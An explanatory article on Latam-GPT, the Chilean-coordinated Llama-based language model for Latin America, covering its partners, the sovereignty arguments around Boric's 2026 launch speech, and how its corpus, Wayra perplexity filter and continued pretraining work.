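# Latam-GPT and the Latin American case for sovereign AI

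## What is Latam-GPT, and what does "sovereign AI" mean?

Latam-GPT is a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) for Latin America and the Caribbean. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, CENIA, coordinates the project. President Gabriel Boric presented the model on 10 February 2026 as an act of sovereignty, and since 1 June 2026 anyone who accepts its licence has been able to download it. It works in Spanish, Portuguese and English. Its developers trained it further on text from the region because the best-known models are trained mostly on English-language material and cover Latin America less well.

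Latam-GPT is not independent of the foreign companies behind those models, though. It began as Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, the US company that owns Facebook. Whether it is "sovereign" therefore depends on what the word means here, which is easier to settle once the technical terms are defined.

### The technical terms

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and by repeating this it can write an answer, a summary or a translation. These pieces, called tokens, are words, fragments of words or symbols, which the software turns into numbers. A Spanish token averages about four characters, according to *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), a yearly study by CENIA and the UN's economic commission for the region. The regional text for Latam-GPT came to about 297 billion tokens, which at that average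 would fill a little under two million 300-page books.

Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a model. During training, the software predicts the next token, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Latam-GPT has about 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they need roughly 140 gigabytes of graphics memory just to load, so a university or a company can run the model on several large processors, but a home user normally can't.

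Training a model of this size from nothing is expensive, and most teams with small budgets don't try. They take a base model, meaning a general model that someone else has already trained, and adapt it. The Latam-GPT team did this in two stages:

- Continued pretraining: the team trained Llama further on a large body of new text, with the same guess-the-next-token exercise as before. This is the stage at which a model can pick up facts about, say, Peruvian festivals.
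- Supervised fine-tuning: the team then trained it on example requests paired with good answers, so that it would follow instructions instead of merely continuing a text.

Continued pretraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses some of its old abilities as it learns new material, because the same parameters hold both.

Latam-GPT so far has open weights but is not open source in the strict sense. A model has open weights if people can download its parameters and run them on their own machines, subject to a licence. Strict open source requires the weights, the code and enough information about the training data, all on terms that allow any use. Many reports call Latam-GPT open source, as do Soto and colleagues and Linna (2026), in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, written for a European Commission observatory. The weights are public under Meta's Llama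 licence, but on the model card (the model's fact sheet on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models) the team promised the training text, a data catalogue and a technical report for later. By comparison, the team behind Spain's ALIA-40b released its weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, together with all training scripts and configuration files, according to Hugging Face's *ALIA-40b Model Card*.

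### CENIA, its partners and the product

CENIA is a private corporation with public funding (de Santos, *What is Latam-GPT*, Euronews). It is a non-profit, and some of its money comes from Chile's national research agency. Its director, the computer scientist Álvaro Soto, told Chilean television that it does research, technology transfer and outreach (TVN, *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA*). It is therefore neither a ministry nor a regional body, although Chile's science ministry helped bring in support from other countries.

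The partners have different roles. CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, supplied most of the roughly $550,000 in funding that de Santos reports. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, provided servers and technical help. The Data Observatory, a Chilean foundation, processed more than a billion documents and helped design the systems that clean and sort them. The University of Tarapacá, in the far north of Chile, is to house a computing centre for later versions.

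Then there are the institutions that gave or helped to find text: universities, libraries, ministries and foundations. Soto and colleagues describe the team going "door to door" for them. Among the earliest to join were the council of Chilean university rectors, three Mexican research centres, Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina and Datysoc, a Uruguayan group that also advises the project on copyright. (Soto directs CENIA, so this is the project's own account of itself.)

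Latam-GPT is a component for developers. De Santos notes that, despite its name, it is not an interactive chat service, but then calls it "a large database", which is misleading because the model doesn't look up stored documents. Anything it retained from its training documents is spread across its parameters, and it can get things wrong. Soto compares the model to an engine that CENIA supplies, leaving others to decide what car to build around it. Digevo, a Chilean company, plans customer-service bots for airlines and shops. Soto and colleagues also mention 15 municipal projects in Chile that use the model directly or indirectly.

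CENIA doesn't offer a finished consumer product comparable to ChatGPT. The released model has been fine-tuned to hold a conversation, but somebody has to set it up on suitable machines first. A public chatbot was among the project's plans, according to the trade magazine Intelligent CIO LATAM. On the model card, the team leaves filters, monitoring and testing to whoever builds on the model, and advises against using it in health, education, finance or justice without extra controls. Health and education are among the uses that the project's backers mention most, but a hospital or school system would have considerable work to do on these safeguards before deploying it.

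### Timeline

- **October 2023.** CENIA began the project.
- **February 2025.** Chile's science ministry and CENIA announced the model. The official launch was to follow in June 2025, with abilities comparable to ChatGPT 3.5, as Valverde (2025), in *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power*, reported. The launch slipped by about eight months.
- **Later in 2025.** The team finished a first training run and planned a preliminary version for the end of the year.
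- **10 February 2026.** Boric launched the model in Santiago. Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), from the country's official promotion agency, presented it as a platform for regional applications and not as a competitor to the large global models. Developers could not yet download it.
- **End of February 2026.** CENIA and UNESCO's Santiago office signed an agreement on ethical AI in education, which Digital Watch's *New UNESCO and CENIA agreement targets AI literacy and ethical standards* connects with Latam-GPT.
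- **March 2026.** Boric's term ended and a new government took office. The handover report of Chile's Ministry of Science, *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, covers the term in which nearly all the work took place.
- **1 June 2026.** The team published the weights of version 1.0. They arrived without a single test result, as vgaraujov, in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, a language-model researcher's blog post, pointed out. The team updated the files on 8 June.
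- **Late July 2026.** The project's download page, Hugging Face's *LatamGPT*, offered two models: the 70-billion-parameter one and Wayra, a tool with 55 million parameters for sorting text.
- **30 October 2026.** Microsoft and CENIA had signed a two-year memorandum, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). Its first phase gives CENIA $250,000 in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until February 2027, along with technical help. The two also plan case studies in education, health and public services.

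As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a version after 1.0, and the promised data catalogue and technical report do not seem to have appeared. A six-month delay is forgivable for a small team, but it means outside researchers still have to take the composition of the training text largely on trust. That is awkward for a project whose backers advertise transparency as one of its main strengths.

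### Why the published figures disagree

Different articles about Latam-GPT will probably give different figures, most of which were correct for some aspect of the project at some point.

The released version of Latam-GPT has 70 billion parameters, the same as the Llama model it started from, and continued pretraining does not normally change that number. *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025), a commentary published in November by the Washington think tank Brookings, gave around 50 billion, which may go back to an earlier plan. *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026), a briefing from the consultancy Access Partnership, gives "70000 parameters". This is almost certainly a translation error, since Spanish speakers write 70 billion as "70.000 millones".

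The press has mostly repeated an old count of the institutions involved in Latam-GPT. Energy Magazine reported "more than 30 institutions" and 60 specialists in early 2025, and Marca Chile gave the same numbers on launch day a year later. Soto and colleagues report more than 40, which Alexandra García, CENIA's head of partnerships, describes as signed agreements with individuals as well as institutions, with another 40 in preparation. In the slide deck *Latam GPT*, Florez (2026), who leads the pretraining team, counts more than 50 partner institutions in Latin America and lists "strategic collaborating entities" separately. Access Partnership reported more than 60 institutions and close to 200 specialists at the launch. The model card gives the highest number, more than 75, for the alliance that gathered the data. That is the best figure to use for version 1.0, as long as it isn't read as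 the number of owners or funders.

The country counts measure different things, so they can't be put in a single rising line:

- **Eight** is the number of Latin American countries whose institutions supported the project, in AP's *Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America*. De Santos also names eight: Chile, Uruguay, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Peru, Ecuador and Argentina.
- **Twelve**, in Soto and colleagues, is the number of countries with signed agreements. Only ten of them are in Latin America. The other two are probably the United States and Spain, since Valverde lists supporters in both.
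- **Fifteen** is TeleSemana's count of the countries that the participating institutions come from. Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026) has Chile launching the model "together with 15 other countries", which makes 16 and sounds like a treaty between governments. The project is mostly a network of institutions.
- **Twenty** is the number of places that the training data covers, according to the model card. A country can be on this list without any institution there having signed anything.

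The list of twenty includes Puerto Rico, a US territory, but not Haiti, Jamaica or any other Caribbean country where people mainly speak English, French, Creole or Dutch. The "and the Caribbean" in the project's description refers only to Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Puerto Rico.

### What "sovereign AI" means

Brookings treats AI as sovereign when a country or region can control its systems and keep them in line with its own interests, laws, culture and security. This definition is reasonable if "its systems" means the AI systems that the country or region relies on, whoever made them, because most of the AI that Latin Americans use comes from abroad. TeleSemana cites a Microsoft estimate that 24% of working-age Chileans and about 20% of working-age Brazilians used AI in the second quarter of 2026, and very little of that use can have been of Latam-GPT.

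The word "region" is also somewhat problematic, because Latin America has no common government that could exercise this control. CENIA is a Chilean corporation under Chilean law, so a Colombian ministry that depends on it has still handed control to an organization outside Colombia, though a friendlier one.

Control over AI can also be divided. Florez describes AI as a stack of four layers, from bottom to top: chip design, research on model architectures, training of foundation models, and applications. These layers are too broad for questions about control, because the training layer alone combines Meta's base model, text from regional libraries, Amazon's servers and CAF's money. A finer division has eight layers.

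| Layer | What it is | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The processors that do the calculations | Whether a project can compute at all, and at what price |
| Data centre | Servers, buildings and power, which a project can own or rent | Running costs, and which country's law applies to the machines |
| Base model | The general model from which a new one starts | Most of the new model's abilities, and some of its biases |
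| Training data | The text added in further training | Which places, facts and ways of speaking the model learns |
| Licence | The legal terms attached to the model | Who may use, change, rename or sell it |
| Funding | Grants, loans, credits and budgets | Whether there will be a next version |
| Skilled people | Engineers, researchers and data specialists | Whether the region can repair or repeat the work |
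| Running service | The computers and software that answer requests each day | Who can see the requests, and who can switch the service off |

People who say "sovereignty" tend to have one of three aims in mind, and the aims need different layers.

Full self-sufficiency means holding all eight at home, which hardly any country does. Brookings cites Switzerland, which trained its own model from scratch, as proof that sovereign AI is technically feasible, but Switzerland doesn't manufacture the chips. Latam-GPT fails the standard of full self-sufficiency, as does nearly everything else that governments call sovereign AI.

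The ability to switch suppliers is a more modest aim and probably a more useful one. Depending on a foreign company does the most harm when that company can raise its price, change its terms or pull out and the customer has nowhere else to go. Downloadable weights help a great deal because they can run on anyone's machines, if those are large enough. The Latam-GPT team developed the first version in Amazon's cloud, and by October 2026 the model was running on Microsoft's, so the project isn't tied to one provider, though both are American. A base model is much harder to replace than a cloud, because a team that changes it has to repeat the training.

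Soto mostly talks about having a say over a model's content and values. He wants to capture "aspects of our idiosyncrasy that other models do not see". This kind of influence depends on the training data, the fine-tuning examples and the people who choose them, so a region could in principle have it while renting every machine involved. Owning a data centre doesn't guarantee it, because the region could still use the centre to run a model with no knowledge of the region. Latam-GPT's team has limited influence of this kind because a team that adapts a base model inherits the way it splits words into tokens and, as Brookings points out, cultural biases from its original training.

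Florez closes his slides by asking who will control the fine-tuning and censorship of models, their prices, and their deprecation (a company's withdrawal of an older model). Fine-tuning and censorship concern content, while prices and deprecation concern supply. A library in Lima that contributes its archive to the training data gains no protection against price increases or the withdrawal of a model.

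## What did Boric claim at the launch, and how does the argument run?

Boric launched Latam-GPT from a studio of TVN, Chile's public broadcaster. According to the Chilean outlet TVR, the ceremony opened with a reading of "El grito", by the poet Gabriela Mistral, and ended with a performance by Chile's folk ballet. La Nación's *Chile*, which comes from the Italian news agency ANSA, is the fullest press account of the speech, and much of it isn't about software.

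Boric praised the Puerto Rican singer Bad Bunny, whose Super Bowl show he called "a geopolitical act". The US president was talking of updating the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century policy that Boric summed up as "America for the Americans", and Boric saw the show as a reply that everyone who lives on the continent is American. He argued that cultural statements like this one also need expression in language, and that AI now determines language whether people like it or not, so the region should treat AI as an opportunity. He ended with a line that was quoted around the world, "Estamos en la mesa, no somos el menú" ("We are at the table, we are not the menu").

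The news agency AFP translated this as "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu", though the Spanish is slightly stronger, literally "we are not the menu". Boric also said that a Latin American language generator might look like a matter for nerds, but that "we're defending our identity and our right to exist". *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026), an analysis by an Argentine communications researcher, quotes that remark in English.

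The wording of the speech varies a little between reports. Marca Chile's version lists "better infrastructure" among the benefits, which La Nación's does not, and leaves out the menu line. In the Associated Press story carried by WINK News, Boric asks for technological and cultural sovereignty so that the region can join a global conversation, a much milder ambition than a place at the bargaining table.

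### Where the saying comes from

Boric was adapting a stock phrase from American politics, "If you're not at the table, you're on the menu." Popik, who collects the histories of such phrases, calls it a Washington saying of unknown origin and explains that "the table" means the bargaining table.

*MIT Sloan Sports Analytics Conference Quotes* (O'Toole, 2013), a post to a mailing list of dialect scholars, reports that the editors of *The Dictionary of Modern Proverbs* traced the saying to 1993. Their example is the headline of a magazine commentary on a possible accord between Syria and Israel, "Lebanon— At the Table or on the Menu?" This use, about a small country watching its neighbours settle its future, is probably the closest to what Boric had in mind.

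Lobbyists then adopted the phrase. Popik's examples include the car industry, the US Chamber of Commerce and the chemical company Dow. In 2009, a Dow spokesman called it "the crass political answer" to why the company's chief executive was working with Democrats on a climate bill. Companies like Dow had something to trade in negotiations, such as jobs or political support.

By the 2020s, diplomats were using the saying. Zhao reports in *Amid US-China rivalry, Washington takes aim at allies who avoid choosing sides* that US Secretary of State Antony Blinken used it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. A Chinese tabloid complained of a "zero-sum game mentality", while a Chinese scholar thought Blinken was reassuring US allies that they wouldn't become someone else's meal.

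On 20 January 2026, three weeks before the launch in Santiago, the Canadian prime minister urged middle powers at the World Economic Forum to join forces, warning that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu" (Carney, 2026, *Davos 2026*). He also said that Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the giant cloud companies). The press reports of the launch don't connect Boric's use of the line to Carney's speech, and the saying was common enough that Boric could have picked it up anywhere.

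Blinken and Carney used the saying as a warning, with an "if" in it. Boric dropped the "if" and announced that the region had already arrived. He was more careful in his previous sentence, where he said Chile was "positioning" the region as a sovereign player, which describes something still under way. On the day he spoke, no outside developer could download the model.

Carney's speech also contains a demanding standard for such claims. A country that negotiates alone with a great power and accepts what it is offered has, he says, only "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". By that standard, a launch ceremony counts for little until someone in the region gets better terms from someone outside it.

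### What the minister and the director said

Science Minister Aldo Valle said that the project was meant to counter prejudices and generalizations about Latin Americans, and de Santos adds that he objected to a homogeneous picture of the region. As an example, AFP reports that ChatGPT, when asked for a typical Chilean man, portrays someone in a poncho with the Andes behind him. Valle also said that Latin America "cannot simply be a passive user or recipient" of AI, because it could lose a significant part of its traditions that way. He doesn't seem to have explained how, but presumably he worries that people will get more and more of their schoolwork, stories and history from AI systems, and that whatever these systems leave out will slowly drop out of use.

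Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, was more restrained than either politician. He said that with Latam-GPT the region could join the AI revolution "as an active participant". He stressed that the aim was to support local applications rather than compete with the large global models. TVR reports that he called the model a "technological public good".

Soto explains his reasons more clearly in an interview with Wired that Rivero quotes. He said that anyone who used a foreign model to modernize Latin American schools would probably get examples about George Washington. Foreign companies have their own priorities, he said, and "we cannot sit around waiting for them" to ask what the region needs. Asked what success would look like by 2030, he described organizations using the technology in areas such as education, and young people better prepared because their tools reflected their heroes and cultural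 references, but he didn't mention trade, treaties or market share.

The academics the press consulted mostly agreed with Soto about competition. Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile told AFP that the model has "no chance" against the major models on such a small budget. Luis Chiruzzo, a Uruguayan engineering professor who took part in the project, also expected direct competition to be difficult, but thought the region could now begin to develop language models with its own voice.

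These speeches and interviews contain at least four arguments for Latam-GPT. Each has its own premises and could fail even if the others hold, though their supporters tend to treat them as one.

### Representation: foreign models know the region poorly

This is the argument that Boric, Valle and Soto all make. Its premises are roughly these:

- Foreign companies train their models on little text from Latin America.
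- The models therefore know the region badly, or reduce it to stereotypes.
- Further training on regional text corrects this.
- The foreign companies won't soon correct it themselves.

The usual evidence for the shortage of text is weaker than it looks. Latin America Reports says that around 4% of the content in major models is Spanish and 2% Portuguese, while Rivero gives 2–3% for Spanish and Portuguese data. These figures include text from Spain and Portugal, so they don't measure how much material is Latin American. A small percentage can also be a lot of text. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, a realistic size for a large model, 2% is 300 billion tokens, about as much as all the regional text that went into Latam-GPT. Finding out whether a model knows the region badly requires testing it with questions, because the percentages can't settle that.

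Boric said there is plenty of information about the siege of Calais, in medieval France, and far less about the siege of Chillán, in Chile's war of independence. His example illustrates a gap well, but the gap is partly in the written record. If little about Chillán is online, scanning the archives would help every model whose developers can access the scans, including American models.

A Brookings piece makes the more relevant complaint that models default to the Spanish of Spain or misread local acronyms. Its author also asked ChatGPT to describe Latin American culture in 180 characters and got a bland answer about vibrancy, family and music, but that limit probably leaves little room for anything more specific.

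The weakest premise is that foreign companies won't fix the problem. Rivero points out that tuning an existing model on Spanish and Portuguese data costs a rich company very little, so any advantage Latam-GPT has may be short-lived. Valle's complaint about uniform images could also apply to a regional model, which could easily depict Honduras and Paraguay as the same average Latin America. CENIA's general manager told Brookings that representing the region's full diversity will probably take at least a decade.

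The right test is to ask Latam-GPT, the Llama model it started from, and the newest foreign models the same questions about each country in the region, using questions from outside Latam-GPT's training text. Beating Llama would support the argument's point about training data, because it would show that the model had learned from the regional text. But the argument would give a school in Bogotá a reason to use Latam-GPT only if it also beat the newest models.

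### Dependence: whoever owns the model sets the terms

In the reported parts of his speech, Boric touched on technological dependence only lightly, by pointing out that nobody pays licence fees for Latam-GPT. Marcelo Faccina, a specialist in digital development at CAF, spoke more directly at the ceremony about leaving that dependence behind. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) describes the launch as a bid to rely less on US and Chinese technology, and lists "reduced policy control" among the risks of using foreign AI nationwide.

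Suppose a health ministry builds its appointment system on a foreign company's closed model. If the company changes its terms or retires the model, the ministry must pay up or rebuild. So far the argument is sound, and the more a region uses such services the more it matters. (Brookings notes estimates that Brazil is among the world's leading users of ChatGPT.)

The harder part is showing that Latam-GPT is the remedy. It would have to be good enough to take over the ministry's work without itself depending on the same kind of company. Manuel Reyes, an engineer at Chile's Universidad Andrés Bello, told La Tercera that the model may use the region's language but still relies on infrastructure from outside the region.

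A more basic problem is that the ministry is protected by having the weights on its own machines, and it can download the weights of Llama itself or of a Chinese open-weight model just as well. Latam-GPT is a better answer to dependence than those models only if it does the region's work better, which is the representation argument again, or if foreign companies stop publishing new weights and someone in the region has to keep developing models without them.

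The most persuasive evidence that Latam-GPT offers protection would be a public body that moved to it after a foreign supplier changed its terms, or that got a discount by credibly threatening to move. The case would look weak if organizations that leave one foreign service nearly always go to another, or if services built on Latam-GPT falter whenever an American cloud company changes its terms.

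### Capacity: building teaches what buying does not

At the launch, Boric said, "More Latin Americans will be able to understand how AI works." He also promised greater scientific specialization and new networks of collaboration. He has kept to this theme since leaving office. In August 2026, he argued that a country can't develop by exporting raw materials alone, according to CNN Chile's *Boric vuelve a cuestionar el trato a la ciencia* (2026).

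Soto made the argument by analogy, telling Wired that Latin American academics are like people who want to study magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. The comparison is a little off, because researchers anywhere could already download and examine open-weight models, including the one Latam-GPT is built on. They were short of computing power and of experience in running a large training job. The project provided some of that experience. A team that adapts someone else's model learns to collect and clean text and to keep a long training run going, but it doesn't learn to design a model and train it from scratch.

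This argument nonetheless has the most support so far. Rivero credits the project with research networks across 15 countries and practical training for hundreds of people, and suggests comparing the model with a region that only consumes AI rather than with ChatGPT. On this view, even a mediocre model could justify its cost, because half a million dollars is a low price for learning how to train one.

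Skills benefit the region only if the people who have them stay and find more work of the same kind. Brookings warns that most countries lose their best AI researchers to better-paid jobs in richer countries. TVR reports that many of the project's more than 100 collaborators were volunteers, which shows their commitment but also means that Latam-GPT created few jobs to keep them. As a warning, Rivero cites the fibre-optic network that UNASUR, a bloc of South American governments, announced in 2009 to route less internet traffic through the United States. The governments quarrelled, the money fell short, and UNASUR collapsed in 2019 without having built the network.

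Readers can check the capacity argument by looking at where the team works in two or three years, whether other groups in the region train models with its help, and how many university researchers publish work that uses Latam-GPT. If most of the engineers have gone to foreign companies and there is no successor, the region will have paid to train those companies' staff.

### Bargaining: producers get a say in the rules

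The menu line depends on this argument, but the project's own people argue it least. Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's executive director, comes closest. He said in the Associated Press story that the region now understands how to create this technology, and that nobody can regulate what they don't understand. That is a sensible point about competence, since a regulator with engineers to call on will probably write better rules and is harder for a salesperson to fool. But it concerns what a government does at home, and bargaining power means getting other governments and companies to change what they do.

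So far there is little sign of this. *Artificial intelligence* (Deslandes, 2026), an article for the International Bar Association, describes a region whose AI laws and bills mostly follow the European Union's, sorting systems by risk and attaching duties to the risky ones. Peru has had such a law since 2023, Brazil has a similar draft, and Chile's Congress has had a bill since 2024. Chile's new government under José Antonio Kast wants to rewrite that bill. According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), Science Minister Ximena Lincolao finds Boric's text too European and looks to the United States and Singapore, so Chile would be replacing one imported template with another. Most of these laws and drafts are older than Latam-GPT, so they show only that there was little influence to begin with, not that the model failed to bring any.

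The European example is awkward for the premise. AFP puts Europe third in the AI race, well behind the United States and low-cost Chinese models, yet Latin American lawmakers looked to Europe for their rules. The EU's influence seems to come from having a large, rich market under one set of laws. Latin America has a large population but no shared set of laws. Andrea Saffie, a Chilean lawyer whom Deslandes quotes, points to big differences between countries on data protection, consumer rights, cybersecurity and competition. Agreeing on common rules in these areas might strengthen the region's bargaining position more than a language model would. It would also fit Carney's advice that middle powers combine.

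A country also does not need its own model to take part in international talks on AI governance. In July 2026 Lincolao attended a United Nations forum on the subject in Geneva with representatives of more than 100 countries, according to T13. Those countries were represented because they are states, and very few of them can have trained a large language model.

Confirming the bargaining argument would require a case where a Latin American proposal got into an international standard or agreement and the other parties cited the region's technical work as a reason, or where a foreign supplier offered better terms because Latam-GPT was a real alternative. If the region kept copying foreign laws and getting the same contract terms as everyone else, that would count against the argument.

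### Where the slogan goes too far, and where it is fair

Soto claims that the model will be relevant to the region and that people will learn from building it. Boric's line about the table promises more, because it implies bargaining power. The region could be represented in the model and learn to build such systems without gaining any leverage. The phrase "our right to exist" goes further still. Latin America existed before language models and will go on existing even if they leave out places like Chillán. Its history and ways of speaking could plausibly become less visible in tools that people use every day, which is worth some effort to prevent but is not a matter of survival.

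Boric's line can be read more generously, and the speech gives some support for this, since he also talked about a global conversation and about the region having its own critical view of AI. On this reading, the table is where people build AI and argue about how it should work, and being "on the menu" means supplying the text and the customers while others do the building. The line is fair in that sense, because a group of Latin Americans took a large model, decided what else it should learn, retrained it and, by June 2026, had published the result for others to use and criticize. Many countries have nobody who has done that. This work puts the group among the people who make AI, but not necessarily among the governments and companies that settle prices and rules.

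## How was the model built?

Latam-GPT started from a Llama model that anyone could download. Text about Latin America was harder to get, so CENIA and its partners collected and filtered that first. They then continued Llama's training on this text and trained the resulting model to answer requests. The team has explained some of these steps well and others hardly at all, and a few of its numbers are inconsistent.

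### The corpus

The original goal was 100 gigabytes of text from partner institutions. According to Soto and colleagues, the partners supplied more than 900 gigabytes, or about 200 billion tokens, and web pages and other contributions brought the collection to 4.5 trillion tokens. (They also mention 8 terabytes of plain text, which at four characters per token would be only about 2 trillion tokens. The two totals probably come from different dates or different stages of cleaning.)

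The team trained version 1.0 on a much smaller selection of about 297 billion tokens. It calls this selection LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 in its model card, *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (LatamGPT Team, 2026). Soto and colleagues compare this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which was also trained on about 300 billion tokens. The comparison is a little misleading because those tokens were all of GPT-3's training data, while Latam-GPT was built on a model that Meta had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

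Much of the partner material comes from universities, national libraries and congresses. Florez says that nobody had yet used software to copy many of these sources from the web. Brookings mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. The model card lists nearly twenty themes, including food, festivities, mythology, plants and animals, politics, sport, medicine and Indigenous peoples.

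The team hasn't published how many tokens belong to each country or theme. Those counts matter more than the list itself, because a corpus can cover 20 countries and still be mostly Chilean, Mexican and Brazilian. Court rulings and parliamentary records are also easy to obtain in bulk, so formal language could outweigh the way people talk.

It isn't clear how much of the corpus is regional, either. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, by vgaraujov, describes all of it as regional text that the team had permission to use. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), a paper on testing models' knowledge of the region, says only that "a significant portion" came directly from Latin American countries. The second description seems safer. If the partners' share was still around 200 billion tokens when training began, about a third of the corpus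 came from elsewhere.

Some of that third is probably synthetic text, meaning text written by another language model. Florez lists synthetic data, along with focused collection, as a way to get more regional material into training. For example, a generator might turn a library document into an encyclopedia entry or a question and answer. This can help because a model tends to learn a fact better from several wordings than from one. But the team hasn't said which model it used or how much text it generated. A generator working from regional documents would have added new wordings of local facts, while one working without them would have repeated what it learned about Latin America in its own training. The generator was most likely a foreign model, and the project exists to correct how such models describe the region.

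Before training, the data team removed or altered personal details and sorted documents by country and theme. A separate ethics team checked for duplicates, bias and offensive content, and for compliance with the conditions contributors had set. Removing duplicates matters because a model is more likely to memorize a passage that appears many times in its training data.

Copyright was a harder problem. In Soto and colleagues' account, Patricia Díaz, the lawyer who heads Datysoc, says the region's copyright laws contain few exceptions that would help, though Cuba's law is a partial counterexample. This is one reason the project relied on agreements and openly licensed material. The approach is slower than copying the web, but it gives the partners a say in how the project uses their archives.

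### Why web text was not enough

Florez bases the case for all this collecting on Zipf's law, which holds that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The 100,000th most common word, for example, appears about one hundred-thousandth as often as the most common one. A few words therefore make up most of any large text, and a huge number of words hardly ever appear. Florez says Latin American names and dialect terms are among the rare words, at least in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models.

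Rare words are a problem because they lead to few adjustments of the model's parameters, and later training on other text can undo those adjustments.

Suppose the name of a hypothetical festival appears 300 times in 15 trillion tokens of general text and another 300 times in 300 billion tokens of regional text. The regional text only doubles the number of appearances, but the name is fifty times as frequent there, at once per billion tokens instead of once per 50 billion. The regional text also comes near the end of training, so less later material can overwrite what the model learned from it.

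The tokens themselves are often not rare. Llama's tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) probably splits a word such as "Mapudungun", the language of the Mapuche people, into several common fragments. But that particular sequence of fragments rarely appears alongside the relevant facts.

The argument is sound, but the archives may not contain what the web lacks. If neither librarians nor website owners ever wrote about a local dish, the model will have no information about it.

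### What the Wayra filter does

Sorting text on this scale by hand is impossible, so the team built Wayra, a small model whose name means "wind" in Quechua. Wayra estimates perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens, the definition is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Repetitive web menus tend to score very low, and badly scanned pages very high.

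Calculating perplexity properly means running a full language model over every document, which is slow. The developers built Wayra by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. Wayra has 55 million parameters, while the larger model, from Meta's Llama 3 family, has a billion. *WayraPPL*, the developers' conference paper, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between the two models' scores, so they rank texts in nearly the same order (1 would be identical). Wayra needs 2 gigabytes of memory instead of 8, and processes 100 million documents in 0.94 days instead of 10.3. At that rate, a billion documents, roughly what the Data Observatory processed, would take a little over nine days instead of more than three months.

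The tool's fact sheet, LatamGPT's *Wayra Perplexity Estimator 55M*, lists a speed of 50,000 texts per second but also a time of about two hours for 100,000 texts, which is only about 14 per second. The figure in the abstract works out to about 1,200 per second and looks more believable.

A developer can use the scores to discard bad text or to order training text from easy to difficult, which is called curriculum learning. In the abstract, the developers report that ordering text with Wayra gave better results for the computing power used than two methods that needed less computation, one based on counts of short word sequences and the other on text length. Florez mentions perplexity in connection with curriculum learning. The team hasn't said whether it also used Wayra to discard documents, or what cut-off it would have used.

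The cut-off matters because Wayra learned from a Meta model which text to score as surprising. A page full of Paraguayan slang and a page of scanning errors could both score high, so a strict filter might discard material the project went door to door to collect. A team can instead treat high perplexity as a sign of novelty, and the fact sheet's suggested citation describes the tool as a way of estimating "data novelty". Wayra also reads at most 512 tokens at a time, or about 2,000 characters of Spanish, so a long court ruling needs several passes.

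### Continued pretraining and the risk of forgetting

The team then trained Llama 3.1 70B on the corpus in two phases. The first used about 240 billion tokens of a general mix, and the second used about 60 billion tokens of higher-quality text and questions with answers. Saving the best material for last makes sense because the final phase is likely to noticeably affect the finished model. The question-and-answer format probably also helps the model produce facts when users ask for them directly.

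The main setting that the team had to choose was the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. In its simplest form, the rule is

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient shows how the prediction error would change if the parameter rose slightly. With a high rate, the model picks up the new text quickly but overwrites more of what it knew. With a low rate, it keeps its old abilities but may barely learn the new material. Florez calls this "Forget Vs Adaptation". His slides describe a rate that starts high for this kind of training and then falls along a cosine curve, gently at first, faster in the middle and gently again towards zero.

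The slides don't show which learning rate the team used for the release. One gives starting values of 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, and another compares runs at 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The highest of these values, 10⁻⁴, is two-thirds of Meta's peak rate in the original training (1.5 × 10⁻⁴), and the lowest, 10⁻⁷, is 1/1,500 of it.

Florez showed what can happen when the balance is wrong. In one run, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and university subjects, fell from 73% to 63%. Guessing would get about 25%, since each question has four options, so the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing (from 48 points to 38). That is a large loss because general knowledge was the main reason to start from Llama.

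The fall probably comes from an early experiment and may not reflect the released model's score, since Florez presented it under the question "What could go wrong?" before turning to remedies. The starting score is also lower than the 79.3% that vgaraujov gives for the Llama base model on MMLU, so the team may have tested differently.

The two remedies were a lower learning rate and replay, which means mixing text like the original training data into the new text so that the model keeps training on both. Meta has not released Llama's training data, so the team had to replay substitute text, which covered science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Replay also uses part of a fixed token budget, which leaves less room for text about Latin America. Florez's chart compares runs with replay at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ against a run without replay at 10⁻⁴. Because the learning rate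 also differs, it is hard to say how much replay itself helped.

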